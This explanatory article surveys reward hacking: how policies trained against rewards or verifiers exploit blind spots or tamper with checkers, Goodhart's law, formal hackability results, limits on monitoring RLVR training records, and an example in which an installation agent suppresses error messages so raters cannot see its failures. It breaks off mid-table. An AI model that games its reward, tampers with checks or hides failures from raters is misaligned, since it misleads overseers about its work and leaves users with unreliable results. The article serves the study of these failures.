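# Learned policies that hide changes from an evaluator, and optimisation against a checker's signal

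## What it means to train a policy against a checker

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer system improves by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts so that the actions that earned more reward become more likely. Whatever produces the reward usually checks only part of the work. A program that grades maths problems, for example, may check the final answer and ignore the working. Training can then keep the score high while the unchecked parts change or get worse. Some engineers want this, such as when they shrink a model and require only that its accuracy hold. In other cases it is an unintended result of rewarding only what is checked.

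### Policy, reward and checker

A policy is the learned rule that chooses actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The policy takes in the current temperature and turns the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many attempts it learns a rule such as "on below 70, off above" without a programmer having written it.

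Suppose the thermometer hangs right beside the heater. A policy can then earn full reward by warming that corner while people at the far end of the room stay cold. People's comfort is the true objective, which is what the designers want whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy reward is the score that training uses instead. The thermometer and its scoring rule are the checker, the number on the thermometer is the measured outcome, and the room is the underlying structure that the checker takes its reading from. A checker can also be a person, here called a rater, or a program or model that accepts, rejects or scores an output, called a verifier.

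Designers can seldom train on the true objective. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) argue in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function is often more accurately seen as a proxy for the objective than as its definition, because few real tasks can be fully written as a formula.

### Two ways of producing the reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Raters compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. From these choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer: the wider the gap between two scores, the likelier it is that people would prefer the higher one. The language model, now the policy, then answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training shifts the policy toward whatever scores well. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model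 whose method ChatGPT inherited, Lambert gives 33,000 prompts for training the reward model and 31,000 for this last stage. By then the raters have left the loop, and a habit that once pleased them, such as an authoritative tone, can go on earning reward in answers that do not deserve it. To limit this, developers charge the policy for drifting from its starting point. Training maximises the average of

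r(x, y) − β · D(π, π₀)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy π has moved from the starting model π₀, and β sets the price of moving.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checking function. For a maths problem, the function compares the final answer with the known one. For code, it runs unit tests, which are small programs that call the code and compare its output with the expected output. Training samples several answers to each question, shifts the policy toward those that pass, and repeats the process, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times on the same questions. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented family of language models. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 then made the method standard across the industry.

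People disagree about how far an automatic verifier closes the gap between what is rewarded and what is wanted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists only one failure mode for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an answer that passes the check without being correct, such as code that passes weak tests. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty for drifting from the starting model, partly because these rewards are less prone to over-optimisation. That may well be right where the risk is misjudged answers, but a verifier can judge every answer correctly and still test too little of what matters. When the *Tulu 3* team lowered β, the weight on the drift penalty, the policy drifted further and its average score over a broad set of tests typically fell, though one group of runs went the other way. Some of the team's smaller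 models reached 89.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, compared with 87.6% for the version they released, but tended to do worse on other tests. Such a drop can happen even if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer.

### Edits that leave the reading alone

All of this fits one general form. Let s be a structure and m(s) the measured outcome. The policy edits s into s′ and receives

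R = [1 if m(s′) = m(s), otherwise 0] + λ · d(s, s′)

where d is the amount of change and λ is the bonus per unit of change. Take all the structures that share the original reading. The first term is 1 for every one of them, so the checker gives the policy no reason to prefer one to another. Only the bonus separates them, and it is largest for the structure furthest from the original. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, call such sets equivalence classes. Their example is a valid proof and a wholly fabricated argument that receive the same score from a flawed checker.

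In a small example, four accounts hold 70, 10, 10 and 10, and the checker reads only the total, 100. The reward is 1 if the total is unchanged, plus 0.01 for each unit moved. The amount moved is the sum of the decreases in individual balances.

| Edit | Balances afterwards | Total | Reward if the checker reads the total | Reward if it also reads each balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
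| Remove 60 from the first account | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Move 60 from the first account to the second | 10, 70, 10, 10 | 100 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The policy loses the point for the total if it steals units, but not if it moves them between accounts. There are 176,851 ways to spread 100 whole units over four accounts, and a checker that reads only the total gives the same result for all of them. If no balance may fall below zero, the edit with the highest reward moves 90 units, so that everything ends up in one of the smaller accounts, and earns 1.9. Emptying all four accounts would earn more only if the bonus rose above 0.1 per unit, ten times its present size.

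If the checker also reads each balance and gives the reward of 1 only when all four are unchanged, it accepts just one structure instead of 176,851. Moving 60 then earns 0.6, and no edit earns more than doing nothing. This fix depends on how the designers count change. If they rewarded every transfer and ignored the net result, the policy could send 60 across and back, leave every balance unchanged and earn 2.2.

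### Who wanted the change

The same gap between reading and structure turns up in three situations, and they differ in what the designers were after.

Sometimes concealment is the stated goal. In community membership hiding, a policy edits the links in a social network until a detection program stops placing a certain person in a group. This reverses the general form, because the policy is rewarded for changing the program's output, while the designers limit its edits so that most of the network stays the same.

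In other work, the designers want to preserve the checker's reading for a practical reason and have no wish to deceive. Network compression, for example, removes parts of a neural network or makes them less precise to save memory, with a reward for keeping accuracy steady. The network's behaviour on inputs outside the accuracy test may still change, for the same reason that money moved between the four accounts.

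A policy may also learn to exploit a checker's blind spot when nobody asked for this and the reward contains no bonus for change. Wang and colleagues argue that this happens because a policy can often reach a high score more easily in the blind spot than by doing the task. RLVR gives the same reward for an answer that the policy derived as for a lucky guess preceded by invented reasoning. If guessing is easier to learn, training will tend to favour it. Evidence from policies rewarded for hiding changes does not carry over directly to these cases. A policy that hides a person from a detector because it was rewarded for doing so shows what optimisation can achieve, but not how often training leads a policy into a blind spot without such a reward. Finding that out requires measuring what the checker does not cover.

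Tampering with the checker differs from all three. Wang and colleagues classify rewriting tests and exploiting logging systems separately from using blind spots. In the accounts example, the policy would alter the adding-up program so that it printed 100 whatever the balances were. Removing 60 would then earn 1.6 and the reading would be false, whereas moving 60 between accounts leaves the reading true because the accounts still total 100. Extra readings help against rearrangement, but they do little if the policy can rewrite those too, in which case the designers have to put the checker out of its reach. The distinction is clear for an adding-up program but less so for a rater or a judge model, because a persuasive passage in the output can sway the verdict without changing any code.

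Indifference can also be mistaken for hiding. If the bonus in the accounts example is set to zero, every arrangement with the right total earns exactly 1.0, so any drift in the balances during training is a by-product, like the cold end of the heated room. With the bonus restored, the policy is rewarded for movement, and would earn the same if the account holders watched every transfer. Strictly, a policy is hiding something only if its reward depends on somebody failing to notice. A fine for each transfer that an inspector spots would create such a reward, because a policy that made transfers only between inspections would then outscore one that ignored the timetable. An investigator could test for the difference by changing only the inspection timetable, which would not affect the indifferent policy's behaviour.

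### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law describes the tendency of a measure to fail under this kind of pressure. It is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who worked at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985. *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997) recounts how he and his colleagues found in 1970 that the public's demand for money followed a stable equation. The Bank used this finding to argue for abolishing direct limits on lending, since adjusting interest rates should then be enough to keep money growth steady. The new regime began in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 broad money, the Bank's main gauge, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the equation broke down within a couple of years of being estimated.

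Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the change of regime, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits, though critics blamed lax policy. At one point banks offered such high rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money straight back. Such borrowing raises the measure without funding any purchases. Narrow money, which was not the Bank's main gauge, stayed close to what its equation predicted throughout. In other developed countries too, the measure that broke down most clearly was almost always the central bank's preferred indicator.

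Goodhart's law began as what Goodhart calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia published his two papers the following year. In the original formulation, as given in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), a pattern found in past data is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Strathern reworded this in 1997 as the more familiar "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", according to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a central-banking blog. The severity of the outcome is left open in both versions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is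 harmful. The paper proves that which law applies depends on how often very large discrepancies between measure and goal occur.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the law into four variants:

- Regressional: the measure equals the goal plus noise, so whoever selects the highest readings also selects for luck.
- Extremal: the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range and fails beyond it, like a wind gauge that reads low in a gale stronger than its design allows.
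- Causal: someone changes the measure by a route that does not pass through the goal, as when a teacher alters the marks and the pupils learn nothing.
- Adversarial: other people or systems with goals of their own respond to the measure, as in the story of the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that their categories do not match what Goodhart was originally discussing. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that the regressional variant only describes the error that any imperfect measure must have, whereas Goodhart's law is about things going unexpectedly wrong.

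Where a trained policy belongs in this scheme depends on how strictly "adversarial" is defined. Under a loose definition, the cobra story looks like the closest match, because the policy collects its reward, like the bounty, in a way the designers had not considered. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the word only for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. Under that definition, an answer padded because length once correlated with quality is a causal failure rather than an adversarial one. The models in those experiments were too weak for adversarial strategies, and the paper warns that the regularities it measured may break down once models are capable of them.

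## Why raising a checked score can lower the real one

Reinforcement learning allows more precise statements than Goodhart's law. The proxy reward and the true objective each assign every policy a number, so researchers can ask exactly when the two rankings disagree and whether someone who sees only the proxy score could tell.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the proxy reward that a policy π collects on average over a run, with later rewards discounted, and J₂(π) for the true reward. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

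J₁(π′) > J₁(π) and J₂(π′) < J₂(π).

Moving from one policy, π, to another, π′, can raise the score while lowering the true reward, which is what the designers care about. If the set of policies contains no such pair, the score is an unhackable proxy for the true reward.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because any plan that raises the proxy score cleans at least one more of the scored rooms, and leaving the kitchen dirty can at most cancel that gain. A proxy that scores only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth more to the owner.

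The safe proxy is safe only while the robot must follow a fixed plan. If the robot may also choose at random, a worse policy can score higher than a better one. For example, cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, scores 0.5 on average and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while cleaning the kitchen every day scores 0 and is worth 1.

This is an instance of the paper's main theorem, which uses two more terms. A reward function is trivial on a set of policies if every policy in the set earns the same reward under it. Two reward functions are equivalent on the set if they rank its policies in the same order. The theorem covers any environment with finitely many states, all reachable, and a finite number of actions, at least two. If the policy set contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the policy set are equivalent on it. A set is open if, from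 any policy in it, one can shift the action probabilities slightly in every possible direction without leaving the set. The set of all policies that give every action a nonzero probability is open.

A proxy that is both informative and perfectly safe has to rank policies exactly as the true objective does. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function points in one direction in the space of those frequencies. When two reward functions point in different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises one reward and lowers the other, and an open set of policies always has room for that change. Considering only policies that already score close to the maximum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help, since both sets still contain open sets, as Skalse and colleagues show.

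For a finite set of policies, by contrast, an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward always exists, provided the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on a single line. This condition is a correction from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). It is needed because, along a line, a reward function can only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order, or as all equal. The result is somewhat reassuring for a developer choosing among five finished models, although it guarantees only that such a proxy exists, and the developer may not have it. It is less reassuring during training, where the parameters vary continuously.

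A verifier is hackable if it wrongly accepts even one answer to a question. A policy that always gives that answer scores 1 and is never right, while a policy that alternates between the correct answer and a rejected one scores 0.5 and is right half the time.

The label "hackable" means only that a bad pair of policies exists somewhere, which Skalse and colleagues say is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts pairs that training would almost never reach. It also counts policies with a low score and a high true reward, most of which are harmless because optimising the score is unlikely to produce them. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

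In another respect the definition is narrow, because it requires the true reward to fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which an automatic search over prompts raised a judge model's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary. Precision at identifying defects, the system's actual job, stayed the same. On those two measures the pair of policies does not meet the definition, although most people would call the change gaming the judge.

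### Why the true reward can rise first

When a proxy points in a different direction from the true objective, training on it often does harm only late in the process. Karwowski and colleagues explain why. In the space of action frequencies, the possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy roughly in the direction in which the proxy rises fastest. As long as the angle between the proxy and the true objective is below 90 degrees and the policy is in the interior, each step also raises the true reward. When the policy reaches a face, it can no longer continue in that direction, so it moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

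An example with two questions, each with two possible answers, is enough to show how raising the proxy can lower the true reward. Let x be the probability that the policy picks answer B on question one, and y the probability that it picks B on question two. Each policy is then a point (x, y) in a square. Let the proxy be 3x + y and the true reward be x − y, and let the policy start at x = y = 0.4.

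| Point in training | x | y | Proxy, 3x + y | True reward, x − y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| x reaches its limit | 1.0 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| End | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

The proxy mistakenly rewards B on question two, but this matters little at first because x rises three times as fast as y. Once x reaches its maximum, the policy can raise its proxy score only by choosing B more often on question two. Its real score then falls until all the earlier gains are lost, while its proxy score keeps rising.

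The true reward can fall at a face only if the angle between the proxy and the true objective is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the face, so a close proxy is less likely to fail. The policy meets one face after another, and each time the proxy gains less for the same distance travelled. Karwowski and colleagues show that this makes a fall in the true reward more likely the longer training continues.

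The experiments measured how often this happens in many small generated environments: grids, grids with a cliff edge, branching trees, and random worlds of up to 512 states. Each environment had a randomly drawn true reward and ten proxies, made by blending the true reward with an unrelated one in varying proportions. The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how the rewards were mixed and shouldn't be read as a failure rate for language models. It does show that the pattern can arise from randomly drawn rewards, without a clever policy or a specially built trap.

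The geometry suggests when to stop. Suppose the designers know that the angle between proxy and true objective is at most θ. Training should end at the first step for which

(gain in proxy) ÷ (distance moved) < sin θ × ‖R₁‖,

where ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy reward as a vector, counting only directions in which policies can differ. Below that threshold, some true objective consistent with the bound would get worse. In the example the angle is about 63 degrees and the threshold 2.83. The proxy gains 3.16 per unit of distance until x reaches its limit and 1 afterwards, so the rule stops training at the best point on the path.

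The stopping rule is cautious, so it can forfeit true reward by stopping too early. If the true reward had been x + 7y, its angle to the proxy would have been the same and the rule would have stopped at the same point, but continuing would have raised the true reward. Stopping would have forfeited 2.8 of the 4.8 units available. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward but lost an average of between 10% and 44% of it, depending on the kind of environment.

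The rule also depends on how accurate θ is. Designers who believed that the angle in the example was at most 15 degrees would set the threshold at 0.82, carry on past the corner and lose everything. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with an expensive but trustworthy evaluation, such as expert judgement, which means measuring the true objective at least some of the time. Their method also needs the policy's action frequencies, which are hard to estimate in large environments.

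### Counting what the verifier accepts

For language models trained against a verifier, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use two quantities instead of the polytope. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an output, and let q be the hacked share, the fraction of accepted outputs that are wrong. The probability of a correct output is then p(1 − q), and the probability of an accepted error is pq. Training rewards a higher p regardless of q.

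Some made-up numbers show what this allows.

| | Accepted, p | Hacked share, q | Accepted errors, pq | Correct, p(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| After training, outcome A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| After training, outcome B | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

In outcome A, the reward has risen by 0.20, but the policy is right less often than before. On a reward chart, A still looks more successful than outcome B. In B, the hacked share has also grown, but correctness has improved because the policy now passes often enough to make up for it. A growing hacked share is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that correctness has fallen.

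Moya and colleagues give the exact dividing line. At any moment in training, correctness falls if and only if

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p).

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted outputs shift toward errors, and the right side is the correctness gained from passing more often. With the table's values before training, q would have to rise 1.6 times as fast as p for correctness to fall. With the values at the end of outcome A, after both p and q have risen, 0.7 times as fast is enough.

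### When the hacked share grows

What makes q rise at all, if the verifier pays the same for a correct answer and an accepted error? The answer lies in how the policy's parameters connect the different kinds of output. Sort all outputs into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones. For each group there is a direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the log-probability of that group fastest. Call these directions g for correct outputs, h for accepted errors and n for rejected outputs. Under idealised training, which follows the exact gradient of the reward in infinitely small steps, the hacked share grows if and only if

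(h − g) · (g − n) + q‖h − g‖² > 0.

Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. The vector g − n is the change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones, and h − g is the change that favours accepted errors over correct outputs. If the two vectors point partly in the same direction, learning to produce correct outputs rather than rejected ones also tilts the policy toward accepted errors. For example, in a coding model, the habits that help any program pass the tests, such as matching the expected output format, might help a program with memorised answers even more than one that solves the problem. Leakage would then be positive. It can also be negative, in which case the same learning tilts the policy away from accepted errors.

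The second term, hack bias, is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the reward signal in proportion to their share of accepted outputs, so a larger share reinforces them more strongly. If the directions stay fixed, an increase in q leads to further increases.

In the simplest policy, which has one question, one answer of each kind and a separate parameter for each answer, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q. The hacked share then grows only if q is above one half, because the accepted answer that the policy already gives more often receives more reinforcement. Such a policy starting at q = 0.2 would drift toward correctness, so outcome A requires parameters that link the answers differently.

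The full expression for the growth rate of the log-odds of q is the sum of the two terms multiplied by p(1 − p). When the verifier accepts nearly everything, this factor is close to zero and the hacked share stops changing. The reward does not bring the share back down, because a policy that always passes earns the maximum even if the verifier is accepting errors.

Moya and colleagues tested the condition in a small artificial task with eight prompts and 16 answers of each kind per prompt, where they could compute every probability exactly. The verifier initially accepted two thirds of outputs. Leakage began at −1 and hack bias at 4q, where q is the starting hacked share, so growth required q to be above one quarter. When q was 0.1, correctness and reward rose together throughout the run. When q was 0.3, correctness rose and later fell, and when q was 0.5, it fell throughout.

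They then kept the starting share at 0.3 and changed only the features of the rejected answers, which set the starting leakage. With leakage at +1, correctness began to fall almost at once. At −1 it fell later, and at −3 it did not fall within the plotted range. All these runs began with the same acceptance rate and the same hacked share, so even a designer who knew both numbers could not have used them to predict in which runs correctness would fall.

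Real training takes finite, noisy steps, unlike the idealised training that makes the mathematics tractable. In the artificial task the finite steps made little difference, and at the largest step size tried, the measured quantities differed from the theory by about 0.01. The team also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose ending was right and whose beginning was wrong. After 20 rounds of RLVR, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had planted the hint and had trained the model beforehand to produce correct answers as often as wrong answers that the verifier accepted. The experiment therefore shows how far the process can go once an easy exploit is in place, but it does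 not measure how often training finds one on its own.

### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove three limits on a developer's ability to catch this by watching training closely. They assume the developer has a record of every prompt, output, verdict, parameter value and gradient, but no information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts.

Suppose a question has three possible answers, X, Y and Z, and the verifier accepts X and Y but rejects Z. In one world X and Y are both correct, and in another Y is wrong. If the same training run starts in both worlds with the same random seeds, the policy's samples, the verifier's verdicts and the parameter updates will match at every step, because nothing in the procedure depends on whether Y is correct. The two training records are then identical, so an alarm computed from the record must sound in both worlds or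 in neither. If the alarm involves chance, its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. We therefore can't tell from the record alone whether the verifier accepts any wrong answers.

Even if the developer learns from elsewhere that some accepted answers are wrong, the record doesn't show which ones. X could be right and Y wrong, or the reverse. Both cases contain accepted errors and produce the same record, so any label a monitor gives X is correct in one case and wrong in the other. In at least one of the cases, the monitor is therefore wrong with probability at least one half.

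The third limit is on repairing the policy without finding each error. No adjustment to training based only on the record can guarantee, in both worlds, that accepted errors become rarer and correct answers don't. The adjustment is the same in both worlds, and so is its effect on how often the policy says X and Y. If it makes Y rarer and X no rarer, it reduces accepted errors in the world where Y is wrong but reduces correct answers in the world where Y is right.

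In the artificial task, the researchers added a penalty on steep reward gradients, an existing method against reward hacking, and scored each run under two opposite assignments of which accepted group was correct. Without the penalty, training met the goal at every recorded moment under one assignment and at none under the other. With the heaviest penalty, it never met the goal under the first assignment and met it less than a quarter of the time under the second. Changing the penalty therefore changed which assignment had the better result, and nobody could tell from the record which assignment was correct.

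The usual charge for drifting from the starting model runs into the same limit, because it takes no account of whether a movement is good. Moya and colleagues derive a ceiling on how much the probability of an accepted error can change when training begins at the starting model:

√((1 − p₀) ÷ 2β),

where p₀ is the initial acceptance rate and β the weight on the penalty. If the verifier accepts half the outputs at first, a β of 0.1 gives a ceiling above 1, which rules out nothing, and keeping the change below 0.1 takes a β of 25. Actual changes may be far smaller than the ceiling. Still, as Wahi points out, distance from the start does not settle how vulnerable a policy is, because a small move can be enough to concentrate probability on an exploit that was close by all along.

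### How far the assumptions hold

These limits amount to the almost trivial point that no information about correctness comes out of a run if none goes in. They are useful mainly as a guard against inferring from a smooth reward curve, or from any other statistic of the run, that the model is getting better at the task. How much they matter in practice depends on three assumptions.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that nobody knows anything about correctness except through the verifier, but developers usually do know something. In the proof's swapped world, a program that prints memorised test answers might be correct and an honest solution wrong, and anyone who can read code would immediately dismiss that world. The theorem does not cover a monitor that uses such knowledge to examine the content of outputs, as the paper acknowledges. Nor does it cover a developer who pays an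 expert to label even a few accepted answers, and the remedy that Moya and colleagues propose uses audits of this kind. The limits that the theorem establishes apply most strongly to tasks where people cannot easily judge the work themselves, which are also the tasks where they most want an automatic verifier.

The theory also assumes a fixed verifier. If developers add tests during training, the set of accepted errors changes, and the growth condition no longer describes the whole process. New tests that reject previously accepted outputs also add the kind of information that the proofs exclude.

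A verifier's error rates can change during training even if the verifier doesn't, because the policy changes what it submits. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites a verifier that worked without reference answers. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers got stronger. An error rate measured once, on a fixed set of outputs, may therefore be badly out of date by the end of training.

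The assumption that the verifier never rejects a correct answer is the least realistic. The same review reports one set of results in which the verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. Because p(1 − q) omits correct answers that the verifier rejects, total correctness can fall even when p(1 − q) rises. Suppose acceptance rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the hacked share stays at zero, so every accepted answer is correct. If correct but rejected answers drop from 0.3 to 0.1, total correctness falls from 0.8 to 0.7. Moya and colleagues show that their growth condition still holds among accepted outputs in this case. The three limits also still hold, because a verifier that can err in both directions is consistent with even more possible worlds.

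### When a flawed proxy does no harm

Some errors in a proxy are harmless. If a proxy adds a constant to the true reward, or multiplies it by a positive constant, its scores are wrong but it still ranks outcomes correctly. Wahi uses the additive case to show that imperfection alone does not imply any particular curve.

A proxy can rank individual outputs correctly and still rank policies incorrectly. Suppose three answers have true values of 0, 1 and 10, and the proxy scores them 0, 9 and 10. The order is the same, so a system that draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score will pick the same one under either measure. But a policy that always gives the middle answer scores 9 and has a true value of 1, while a policy that gives the best and worst answers equally often averages 5 on both measures. The proxy therefore ranks the worse policy higher. Training that reaches the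 best answer would end well, but training that stops partway might not. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues requires the proxy to preserve the ranking of policies, which depends on their average scores.

Random mistakes are also fairly benign. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models a verifier that flips its verdict at random, and defines J as the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If J is above zero, training still drives the share of wrong answers toward zero, and the noise only slows this down. If J is below zero, wrong answers take over. Experiments on Python tasks with artificial noise showed the same boundary. The model assumes that the policy already gives some correct answers, since training cannot reinforce answers the policy never produces.

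The apparent contradiction with the growth condition arises because the effect of a verifier's errors depends on which wrong answers it accepts. Take a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so that J is 0.6. If its mistakes are random, every wrong answer earns 0.3 on average against 0.9 for a correct one, and the policy learns to answer correctly. If the 30% instead consists of certain wrong answers that pass every time, those answers earn 1, which is more than correct answers earn on average. J is the same in both cases at the start of training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested hand-made patterns of systematic error on a simple task and found slower learning, a plateau or a collapse, depending on the pattern. J did not reliably predict the outcome. *Checking the Checkers* also concludes, from the wider literature, that the kind of error matters more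 than the rate.

The errors in real test suites are systematic but perhaps not always easy to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models against real but weak tests for code. The share of accepted errors drifted down in one family and stayed flat in the other two, including in a run twice as long. This is consistent with leakage being negative enough to hold hack bias in check, though the study measured neither. But the averages concealed that close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs. These programs were concentrated in tasks that an analysis of the code and tests could have flagged in advance.

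Finally, a proxy can be harmless because the policy is too weak to reach its flaws. In a mathematical model, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that even a proxy with little information about the true reward can leave people better off than they are now if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. With a capable enough agent, the same proxy leads to catastrophe unless the designers specify it in astronomical detail. Good results from a weaker policy are therefore poor evidence that the same checker will be safe for a stronger one.

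## When hiding a failure is the best-scoring policy

A person who rates a policy's work seldom sees all of it. Someone using a chatbot that searches the web, for example, rates the answer without reading the pages behind it. The rater has to guess at what they didn't see, and training rewards whatever makes that guess favourable. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out how this affects RLHF.

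### How a guess becomes the reward

In their model, the policy sees the full state of its surroundings at every step, while the rater sees only an observation of each state, such as a line in a log. From these observations the rater forms a belief, meaning a probability for each possible course of events, and values the run at its expected return (total reward) under that belief. If the log leaves two courses of events equally likely, one with a return of 10 and the other with a return of 0, the rater values the run at 5, whichever one happened.

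Lang and colleagues assume that a rater comparing two runs prefers the first with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(a − b))),

where a and b are the rater's expected returns for the two runs and k sets how consistently the rater picks the better one. Ordinary RLHF uses the same formula but assumes that the rater saw everything, so it mistakes a and b for true returns. Suppose that observations are deterministic, meaning that a given state always produces the same observation. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF then favours the policy with the highest apparent return, which is the value the rater would give its runs on average. The same problem affects direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

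### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater can be wrong in either direction. A run's overestimation error is its apparent return minus its true return, or zero if that difference is negative. Its underestimation error is its true return minus its apparent return, or again zero if that is negative. Averaging over a policy's runs gives the two errors for the policy. Lang and colleagues use them to define two faults, each relative to a reference policy:

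- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher overestimation error than the reference policy and a higher apparent return.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower underestimation error than the reference policy and a lower true return.

Deceptive inflation does not require an intention to deceive. Overjustification means giving up real value to make a better impression. In the paper's example, a PhD student has one hour a week with an advisor and spends all of it going through last week's work in detail. The advisor is better informed, but the two of them have no time left to plan the next steps.

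The main theorem assumes deterministic observations. If one policy maximises apparent return but not true return, and another maximises true return but not apparent return, then the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second.

The proof is short. In any run, at most one of the two errors is above zero, so

overestimation − underestimation = apparent return − true return.

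The same equation holds for a policy's averages: overestimation minus underestimation equals apparent return minus true return. The policy that RLHF favours has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the truly optimal one, so it must also have more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation together with a higher apparent return is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower true return is overjustification. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an inequality in which the evaluation error in the policy's favour must grow by at least as much as the true return falls.

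The argument applies to any two policies where one looks better but is worse, including a model before and after training. It doesn't predict how often training will produce such a pair. Overestimation also isn't a fault in itself, since Lang and colleagues give a case where the rater overestimates the truly optimal policy.

### The software installation

The paper's main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers, for a reward of 1, and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computation on graphics cards. Success adds 10 to the reward, and a visible failure subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with error messages suppressed, in which case a success still appears in the log but a failure leaves no trace. A hidden failure subtracts 5 + r, where r is an added penalty because people may object to the hiding.

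When the log contains nothing about CUDA, either the agent never tried to install it or it tried, failed and hid the failure. Let p be the probability that the rater assigns to a hidden failure. In the rater's eyes a silent log then costs p(5 + r) on average, while a visible failure costs 5. Hiding therefore looks better than failing openly if

p < 5 ÷ (5 + r).

The threshold is 0.5 when r = 5 and falls to 0.2 when r = 20, because a rater who objects strongly to hidden failures marks down a silent log on less suspicion. The table assumes r = 5 and an installation that succeeds half the time.

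| Policy | True return | Apparent return if p = 0.3 | Apparent return if p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | −6.0 |
| Install CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide failures | 1.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

Installing openly is the best policy, but if p is 0.3, hiding has an apparent return 1.0 higher and a true return 2.5 lower. The rater overestimates the hiding policy's return by 3.5 on average and judges the open policy's return correctly, so hiding is a case of deceptive inflation. If p is 0.7, RLHF selects the open installation. When Lang and colleagues trained policies in this small environment, the behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicted.

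More suspicious raters may not always be the remedy. For example, the installation might succeed only one time in five, in which case the agent should not attempt it.

| Policy | True return | Apparent return if p = 0.3 | Apparent return if p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
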